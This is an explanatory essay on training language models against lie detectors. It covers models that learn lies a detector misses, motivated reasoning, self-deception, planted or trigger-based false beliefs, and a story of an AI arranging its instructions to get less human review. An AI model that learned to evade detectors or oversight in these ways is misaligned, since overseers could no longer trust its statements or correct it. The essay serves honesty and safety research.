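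Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. A GRPO model tries several lies and learns which score well. A DPO model sees one truthful answer and one lie for each question. This seems to be enough to learn how often the labels favour lying, but not which lies the detector will miss.

Many of the undetected lies told by the model trained with the 57% detector still received higher suspicion scores than true answers did, but not high enough to cross the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

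### When lying should have stopped paying

If the detector flags a lie with probability p, the average score for a lie is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

The truth always scores 1 point, so telling the truth should score better than lying once the detector catches more than a third of lies. With a detector that catches 57%, a lie scores 0.29 points on average, yet the GRPO model trained with that detector lied in 93% of its answers. Models kept lying until the detector caught about 70% of lies.

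The formula treats p as fixed, but training favors the lies that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the lies in a dataset. It catches 85% of one kind, which makes up four-fifths of the lies, but only 10% of the rest. The average lie scores −0.1, which makes honesty look far better. But the lies that the detector usually misses score 1.7 on average. A model that tries several answers to each question will sometimes tell one of these, and training will make them more common. Eventually the model may tell only this kind, and the detector will then catch only 10% of its lies.

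A detector's true positive rate before training can therefore be a poor guide to how likely it is to catch the trained model's lies. With these scores, honesty is the model's best policy only if the detector catches more than a third of the lies of each kind that the model can find.

Even the detectors that produced honest models may not have met this condition. Of the 58,500 lies used in this part of the training, a detector that catches 95% would miss about 2,900, and one that catches 70% would miss about 17,500. Each missed lie would still score 2 points. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the better detector worked partly because it left too few unflagged lies for the scoring model to learn from. When they used a scoring model that learned the exact points for each answer, the detector had to catch about 15 percentage points more of the lies before GRPO produced honest models, which supports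 this explanation.

It is hard to predict what would happen with larger models. Cundy and Gleave expect them to need fewer examples to learn which lies go unflagged, but lie detectors also work slightly better on them. The AUROC rose from 0.981 for the smallest Llama they tested to 0.995 for one with 70 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, although all three became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

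A strong penalty for large changes from the starting model gives the model less chance to discover which lies score well. The resulting honesty comes largely from the starting model, which has to be honest already. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most advanced models could use such a strong penalty, because newer methods for training models to reason use weaker ones.

Despite these risks, developers have a financial reason to use a lie detector in training. Suppose 12,000 of 120,000 answers are lies, and a cheap probe catches 80% of lies with a 5% false alarm rate. On Cundy and Gleave's assumptions, training this probe and reviewing everything it flags would take about 18,000 expensive reviews. The same number of reviews on randomly chosen answers would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average lie would score 1.55 points. With the probe, the average lie would score −0.4,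 as long as the model doesn't learn which lies the probe misses.

A developer could save even more money by skipping the expensive review and treating every flag as proof of a lie. Truthful answers would then score −1 after a false alarm. If f is the false alarm rate, a truthful answer scores 1 − 2f on average, and lying scores worse than that only when p is above (1 + 2f)/3. A 10% false alarm rate raises this break-even point from 33% to 40%. In preliminary GRPO runs, this scheme produced mostly honest models when the detector caught between 80% and 90% of lies. Lying increased again above 90%, where the detector also gave many more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false alarms gave the model extra information about how the detector worked. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch more lies is therefore not always better.

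### What a change of belief would have earned

The experiment doesn't show whether the deceptive models still believed the truth. GPT-4o compared their answers with the background facts, not with their beliefs, so a false answer that a model believed would also have counted as deceptive. Lying is the more natural explanation because the models had the facts in front of them, but they may have misunderstood those facts.

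Cundy and Gleave also never ran the detector on the activity of the model in training. For training, they used it only to label the fixed pairs, based on the original Llama's activity as it processed those answers. During GRPO, the scoring model received only the words of each new answer, so two models that wrote the same words would have got the same score, even if one believed them and the other didn't. The trained model's beliefs could have changed as a side effect, but the training gave such a change no advantage over an ordinary lie. Cundy and Gleave did apply the detector to some of the trained models' activity, but only for measurement after training.

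A developer might prefer a detector that reads the model being trained, because that is the model whose honesty matters. Probes can also supply rewards directly. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses them to train a model not to make up facts. But if a detector reads the model being trained and looks for a mismatch between what it says and what it believes, changing the model's belief could improve the score.

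Suppose a model is helping to sell a car, and the service notes mention a grinding noise. A buyer asks about the gearbox, and the model writes eight answers, scored using Cundy and Gleave's values. In three, it reports a fault, for 1 point each. In another three, it concludes that the gearbox is faulty but says it is sound. The detector flags two of these lies, which score −1 each, and misses the third, which scores 2. In the last two answers, the model reasons that the noise probably came from the road. It sincerely says the gearbox is sound, so the detector has nothing to flag and each answer scores 2.

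Honest answers have earned an average of 1 point, lies 0 and sincere falsehoods 2, so training will strengthen the reasoning behind the sincere falsehoods, in which the model blames the road. Reasoning can lead to a sincere falsehood because, as Smolin and Wilder found, a model's estimates for the same case can vary with the reasoning that precedes them.

Training might instead change the activity the probe measures without changing the belief. The model would then still be lying, but the probe would no longer detect it. The probe's score alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a changed belief.

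### What a false belief costs a model

Whether training favours the false belief over honesty depends on what else the belief affects. The human seller had to weigh the sale against the risk of a breakdown, but a false belief lowers a model's reward only if the training also scores tasks that depend on that belief.

That can be enough to favour honesty. Suppose that out of every 100 training tasks, ten are questions from buyers, and believing that the road is to blame earns the model an extra point on each. Another 20 tasks involve diagnosing faults, and the same belief loses a point on each. It gains 10 points and loses 20, so training should remove it. This argument is strongest for false beliefs about general facts. A model that came to believe that grinding noises are harmless would give bad repair advice, fail questions about mechanics and misread the service notes of other cars.

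But if the model blames the road only when it is talking to a buyer, it gains the 10 points and loses nothing. The argument for honesty is also weaker for facts about a single case, such as whether one car has a bad gearbox or one app had an incident last week, because they may matter in only one conversation. Even then, the belief can become a disadvantage in a long conversation, for example if the finance chief goes on to ask what the engineers should fix.

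Training can't give the model a separate false belief about every car it will ever sell. For distortion to be useful with new cars, the model would have to learn a habit, such as explaining away bad news when a buyer asks. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a model can learn something similar. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document came after a prompt that stated its false fact inside a special tag. They wanted the model to treat anything inside the tag as true.

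After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered 86% of simple questions about new false facts as if those facts were true and without citing the prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. In Sutradhar and Roger's main tests, training a model this way caused no measurable loss of accuracy on general knowledge, science or mathematics. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Models lost that ability when the researchers implanted a single false fact without a tag to confine it.

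These results support the argument for distortion, because they suggest that a model can learn a habit of false belief that is limited to one context, extends to new facts and does little general damage. But when each training step made larger changes to the model, it also became more likely to believe the false facts without the tag.

The lack of measured harm is less impressive than it looks. The general tests weren't about the false facts, so they would have missed most of the harm from believing any one of them, and the models with a fact implanted outright did no worse on those tests either. The beliefs confined to the tag were also weaker, and the models gave them up more easily when a user challenged them. Most importantly, Sutradhar and Roger taught the habit directly, with many documents for each fact. They didn't show that a model would develop it just because a lie detector penalised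 its lies.

Training with a good detector that reads the model being trained seems more likely to distort beliefs about particular cases than beliefs about how the world works. A developer could make such distortion less likely by also scoring the model on other tasks that use the same facts in the same setting. For example, after asking the model to answer the buyer, the developer could ask it to list the repairs the car needs.

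The developer would also need a way to check the result. In another experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for using the false fact without mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes their measure of belief harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning where the fact came from. A detector used in training has the same weakness, which is a good reason to follow Cundy and Gleave's advice and keep a separate detector that isn't used in training.

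### Deception without deceptive thoughts

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that training an AI not to think deceptively could fail even if the detector worked well on every deceptive thought that came up in training. In his view, deceptiveness isn't a separate property that training can remove. If misleading its operators would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI good at discovering useful facts is likely to find ways to exploit it.

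Soares illustrates this with a story that he admits is fanciful. An AI sends instructions to a biology lab. Its training has taught it to drop any thought that looks like a step towards deception, including thoughts about the people who review its instructions. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays. Human review causes the delays, but the AI can't think about that, and it reasons that a delay might lock up the lab for 200 years. So it translates the problem into an abstract form that it also uses for strategy games and network routing, and searches for a solution there. It finds a schedule that gets its instructions through with less review, and none of the steps looks like a deceptive thought.

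The AI in this story misleads its operators partly because it has false beliefs about what they do. If they asked why it chose that schedule, it might sincerely say it was avoiding a technical fault, and a mismatch detector wouldn't flag the answer. Training could stop the AI from looking at problems in new ways, but Soares points out that this would also cripple its ability to solve them.

The best reply is that this AI has a strong goal of getting the lab work done but no comparable goal of being honest, only a habit of dropping certain thoughts. If it also wanted its operators to understand its plans, it would use the same intelligence to look for ways those plans might mislead them, and would then have a reason to ask why the schedule worked. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* similarly proposes shaping an AI's goals instead of penalising its deceptive thoughts. The essay argues that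 an AI like this one could work out whether its plan will mislead people, but doesn't consider the question because none of its goals depends on the answer.

This seems right about what a solution would look like, but it doesn't show that a lie detector would produce one. Penalizing detected lies can teach a model to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. The essay suggests finding an AI's goals inside the model and training on those directly, but describes this as likely to be very difficult.

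Cundy and Gleave's results give the reply limited support. With a detector that caught 68% of lies, the GRPO model stayed honest when a strong pull kept it close to its fairly honest starting point. This suggests that preserving a model's existing honesty may be easier than creating honesty with penalties. Soares would not find this very reassuring, because he expects simple forms of deception to be easy to train away in early systems. He thinks the difficulty comes later, when an AI becomes capable enough to find indirect routes to the same result.

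## False beliefs that a model reports sincerely, and what could reveal them

A language model can learn to reason its way to convenient conclusions even when its training involves no lie detector. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a small model, Llama 3 8B, for one kind of choice and then told it to follow the opposite principle. In one of their five settings, the model had to recommend either an immediate reward or a larger one later, and earned a point for recommending the immediate one. After training, the model received new instructions to work through a list of principles favouring long-term benefit before answering.

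As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and found more ways around them in its reasoning. In one answer it chose the immediate reward and dismissed the later one, saying "I may not even need it in a year". A model rewarded for complying with harmful requests argued that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would help the fight against racism.

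Howe and Carroll had another model rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers also rated 50 of the answers, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's. Motivated reasoning increased in all five settings. In two of these, they rewarded cautious choices in one model and risky choices in another, so the effect doesn't depend on which choice the training favours. No monitor read the reasoning during training, so the models weren't rewarded for disguising it.

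The wording of the instructions may explain part of the effect. The models had to state which answer they thought was correct before going through the principles, which encourages them to justify a choice they have already made. When Howe and Carroll told the models to follow the principles directly, they did so more often. But in most settings they still followed the principles less as training went on, and motivated reasoning usually still increased.

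Howe and Carroll stress that reasoning can be motivated even if the model records it faithfully, meaning that the record shows how the model reached its answer. If the car-selling model writes down its sincere reasoning that the grinding noise came from the road, the record is faithful even though the reasoning was biased towards making the sale, and a reader would find no admission of a lie. Such reasoning can also lead a small monitoring model to approve answers that it would otherwise reject.

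The experiment doesn't show whether the models believed what they wrote. Training may have given them a strong habit of choosing the immediate reward, and the reasoning may be little more than text that leads up to that choice. To check, researchers could show a trained model the same answer from another assistant and ask whether the answer follows the principles. If the model answers no, it understands the principles, and its own reasoning looks more like an excuse than a false belief.

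### What shows before the model starts writing

A model's internal activity can partly predict motivated reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer A. They called the reasoning motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, and excluded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Probes that read the activity just before the model began to write predicted these switches with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82.

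The probes learned to predict a switch, which they could do without finding any trace of the original answer. For example, a model that is unsure of its answer is probably easier to sway, so the probes may partly detect uncertainty. Their success therefore doesn't show that the model still knows the right answer and is about to argue against it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to detect which answer the hint had favoured. In one test with the model Qwen, these probes were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% accurate near the end. This shows that the model retains information about the hint, the source of the bias. To show that it also retains the truth, a probe would have to recover the answer the model would have given without the hint, in cases where the model had switched answers. Gur and Sackeim's experiments on people who failed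 to recognise their own voices leave a similar doubt.

These models also may not have been deceiving themselves. The original answer may have been wrong and the hint right, and deferring to an expert is often sensible. A model that switches for that reason may well believe its new answer. Its written reasoning is still misleading, because it doesn't mention the expert.

### Whether models believe their deceptive answers

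Other experiments compare what a model says with its answer to a separate question about what is true. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), models acted as shopping assistants for a customer who wanted to know whether a cheap product had a certain feature. The product data showed that it did, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. Liang and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained to satisfy customers.

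In one of the models, Llama 3 8B, this training raised the share of answers claiming the product had the feature from 12% to 68% when the data showed it did not, and from 21% to 85% when the data were inconclusive. The researchers measured belief by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability the model gave to each option. They concluded that the training had mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

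The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues use the index

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A model that always says what it believes scores close to 0, and so does one that always says the opposite. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. A self-deceived model would also score close to 0, because it says what it believes, so a high score is evidence against self-deception. The trained models seem closer to the indifferent speaker that David Dunning described, whose claims a good mismatch detector should flag.

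In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models reported after each answer how likely it was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it ("commitment"). Some scenarios put the models under pressure to mislead without telling them to do so. In two of the three main models, reported belief was clearly lower for deceptive answers than for other answers, by between 0.22 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop in commitment was much smaller.

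Low belief in an answer might just reflect the situation in which the model gave it. To check, Asad and colleagues showed each of the two models its answers again in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The models' average belief in their deceptive answers was now 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and the set of scenarios, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. At 0.56, a model is about as likely to accept its deceptive answer as to reject it.

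Further training didn't change this pattern much. Asad and colleagues trained one model on nearly 22,000 examples in which the preferred answer was unethical. It became more likely to defend its deceptive answers, but its reported belief in them hardly changed. When shown those answers and asked whether each was deceptive, it answered yes in at least 95% of cases. Howe and Carroll's models would need a similar test.

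But the way Asad and colleagues selected deceptive answers makes self-deception hard to find. The model that classified the answers also read the reasoning, and had instructions to count ordinary errors as non-deceptive. If a model had convinced itself of a false claim, its reasoning would have looked like an honest mistake, and the classifier would probably have excluded the answer. The low reported belief is therefore good evidence that models often know when they are misleading someone, but weaker evidence that they never deceive themselves.

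Some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely gave a different result. These models answer yes-or-no questions correctly unless the message contains an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name, in which case they give the wrong answer. Two of them, versions of Gemma and Qwen, rated their false answers as true, with average reported beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87. The Qwen version's reported beliefs barely distinguished its false answers from its correct ones.

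Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the false answers, but caution that a model's report doesn't verify that it holds the belief. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly whenever it sees a woman's name may also answer the question about its confidence wrongly. A better test would keep the name in the message and give the model a task that depends on the fact it was asked about. For instance, if the model says that a bridge is open to lorries, a tester could ask it to plan a lorry's route. If the route avoids the bridge, the model was probably lying.

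### False beliefs that researchers put there

The clearest evidence that a model can hold a sincere false belief comes from experiments that train one into it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as common knowledge, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

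The researchers judged how deeply a model held a belief by checking whether it used the claim in other tasks, whether it held on to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for things it really knew. For the first check, the model with the cake belief had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

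Plausible claims mostly did well on all three measures. The model kept its belief when told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. It also kept the belief when another model debated it and pointed out contradictions, and it sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate experiment with a Qwen model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice but then decided on 450°F.

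Slocum and colleagues also applied probes they had trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. The probes usually classified the planted claims as true and the correct versions as false. A mismatch detector using such a probe would therefore not flag the model when it recommended 450°F, and might flag it as lying if it recommended 350°F.

Models believed claims that contradict basic knowledge much less firmly. One model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More sensitive probes, which the researchers trained specifically to find planted falsehoods, also distinguished most of these falsehoods from real knowledge. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier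 events. The model may still believe a claim that these probes detect, because the probes may be responding to the wording of the invented documents, which used more words of surprise than normal web pages do.

These beliefs come from documents written as if the claim were true, so the models resemble the witness with a planted false memory more than a seller who talks herself into a belief. They show that a model can believe a falsehood deeply enough to pass a lie detector, but not that it would form such a belief because the belief earned a reward.

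A belief limited to one context would be the most useful kind for a model that sells cars, but it is harder to judge. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to believe whatever appeared inside a special tag, and examined its internal activity with a tool that translates it into words the model is leaning towards. When the original model processed a tagged falsehood, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as with true facts. The trained model gave up these beliefs fairly easily under pressure, but the tool found no sign that it had recognised the statements as false. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers will find it harder to verify a planted belief if they have also trained the model to hide it.

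### Distortion with and without a detector

Howe and Carroll showed that ordinary reward can distort a model's reasoning, at least in one small model whose training rewarded the unwanted choice every time. They don't know what would happen if only 5% of the training examples rewarded it. There is less evidence that ordinary reward gives models false beliefs. Liang and colleagues found little sign of it, but they measured belief with a plain question about the product, so they might have missed a belief that changed only while the model was talking to a customer.

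The evidence that a lie detector makes self-deception more likely is weaker still. Cundy and Gleave trained models that learned to tell lies the detector missed, but didn't test whether the models had come to believe those lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that models trained against a deception detector either stay honest or become deceptive in ways that evade it. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes mostly failed to flag small models trained to reason that their hostile answers were protective, but that training didn't use a detector.

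No published experiment appears to show that using a lie detector in training caused a model to believe something false. Recent work on lie detectors wasn't designed to settle whether this can happen. Hollinsworth and colleagues aimed to detect only statements that a model believes to be false, which excludes sincere falsehoods. Cooney and colleagues describe training models directly against detectors as an important next step.

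Researchers could test whether lie detection leads a model to deceive itself by training three copies of the model to sell cars. All three earn points for sales. One copy also loses points whenever a detector that reads the model's internal activity flags a lie, and another loses as many points at random. Afterwards, all three diagnose faults in the cars they were selling, still in their role as sellers. If the copy trained with the detector overlooks more faults than the others, the detector has probably distorted its beliefs. If it diagnoses the faults correctly but still tells buyers the cars are sound, it has probably learned to lie undetected.

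### Comparing a model with itself

By comparing a model's answers in different situations, researchers can find some sincere falsehoods without knowing the truth. One baseline is the model's "default belief", a term used by von Klinski and colleagues, who check it by asking each question five times.

The most informative comparison for a model that trades cars might be to give it the same service notes twice, once when it acts for the seller and once when it acts for the buyer. Suppose it puts the chance that the gearbox is sound at 90% when selling and 50% when buying. The notes can support only one figure, so at least one estimate is off by 20 percentage points or more. The comparison can't show which estimate is wrong, or whether the model is lying or has changed its belief to suit its role. But if a good mismatch detector flags neither answer, a change of belief becomes more likely.

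Another test is to compare the model with an earlier version. If the earlier version attributes the grinding noise to the gearbox and the newer one attributes it to the road, the training in between has changed how the model interprets the evidence. That change may be an improvement, since training should also correct mistakes. It is more suspicious if most of the changes favour what the training rewarded, for instance if the newer version is more optimistic only about the cars it is selling.

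These comparisons miss false beliefs that stay the same across situations or versions, as the table shows.

| False belief | Same model in a neutral situation | Earlier version in the same situation | Check against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| This gearbox is sound (held only when selling, because of later training) | Answers differ | Answers differ | Shows the error |
| Cakes bake best at 450°F (planted by later training) | Same answer | Answers differ | Shows the error |
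| A common misconception learned in the original training | Same answer | Same answer | Shows the error |

### Checking claims and scoring probabilities

Checking claims against the world can reveal all three kinds of false belief. It can also change what training rewards, even if the developer checks only some of the claims. Suppose a model earns 10 points for each unchecked false claim, and the developer checks a random tenth of its claims. If the model loses 90 points for each false claim the developer finds, false claims earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 points on average. With any larger penalty, they lose points on average, whether or not the model believes them. The checks have to be random because the model could otherwise learn which claims won't be checked.

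Many claims are uncertain, so a single outcome proves little about them. A model that gives a car a 95% chance of being sound isn't necessarily wrong if the gearbox fails. But a developer can compare the model's stated probabilities with the results for many cars. If the model says 95% for each of 20 cars and six turn out to be faulty, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six or more faulty cars would occur only about once in 3,000 times if the 95% were right.

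Developers can build this comparison into training with the logarithmic score, ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If 70% of cars like these are sound, a model that reports 70% scores −0.61 on average and one that reports 95% scores −0.93. Over many cars, a model scores best by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. The score doesn't depend on whether the model believes its 95%, so a seller who has convinced herself that 70% is too low gains no advantage.

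The developer should also score the model's estimates separately for different situations. Suppose the model gives each of 200 cars an 80% chance of being sound, and 160 of them are, so its estimates look perfectly accurate overall. If it was selling 100 of those cars and only 60 of them were sound, its estimates were 20 points too high for the cars it was selling and 20 points too low for the rest, all of which were sound.

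Outcomes can take years to appear, and some never do. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains models in a simulator that can calculate exactly what the evidence supports at each step. The simulator rewards the model's stated beliefs as well as its actions, so an unjustified belief can be detected before it causes a bad outcome. This method only works where such a simulator can be built, which is much easier for a game than for a real situation such as the sale of a used car.

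### The case for judging statements by their truth

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that society should judge an AI system's statements mainly by whether they are true, not by whether the system believes them. One of their reasons is that a system rewarded both for making a false claim and for being honest can earn both rewards by believing the claim. They call this "strategic delusion", and it is the same loophole that Trivers's theory suggests for people.

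A company might also create such delusions on purpose. It could give a sales assistant false beliefs that mislead customers but do little harm to its other work, and perhaps switch them on only when a customer is present. The assistant would pass every test of sincerity. Sutradhar and Roger's tag suggests that a crude version of this is already possible.

Evans and colleagues give two further reasons that don't involve delusion. First, it may be unclear what a system believes, and a company wanting to avoid a test of sincerity could make its system harder to interpret. Second, responsibility can be unclear in a large system. When a company spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim her colleagues know is false, she hasn't lied, but the company has misled the public. A network of AI systems could mislead people in the same way without any part of it saying something it disbelieves.

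No system can avoid every error, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such from the information it had. A model that calls a gearbox sound after reading about the grinding noise would probably break this standard, even if it sincerely believed the noise came from the road, but a model that relied on a convincingly forged service record would not. The standard treats self-deception much like lying but allows for honest mistakes.

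The main difficulty is that someone must know the truth better than the system does. Evans and colleagues accept that every method of deciding what is true will make errors. They compare people judging a very advanced AI to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They also worry that governments or other political interests could take over the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship or propaganda. To reduce this risk, they would allow AI systems to propose unconventional views and would not tie the judges too closely to past decisions.

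Mistaken judges also create another form of the loophole. If the people who score a model wrongly believe that grinding noises are harmless, the model scores higher by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. It might agree insincerely or come to share their mistake. A mismatch detector could help with the insincere answers, because it doesn't need to know who is right about the noise. This is a good reason to use both kinds of test. Evans and colleagues also expect checks on honesty to be one part of a standard of truthfulness.

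A truth standard is hardest to apply to what a model says about itself. If a model says a gearbox is sound, a mechanic can open the gearbox and check. But when a model denies having a hidden objective, researchers can only look for one in its behaviour and internal activity, which are also their evidence of what the model believes.
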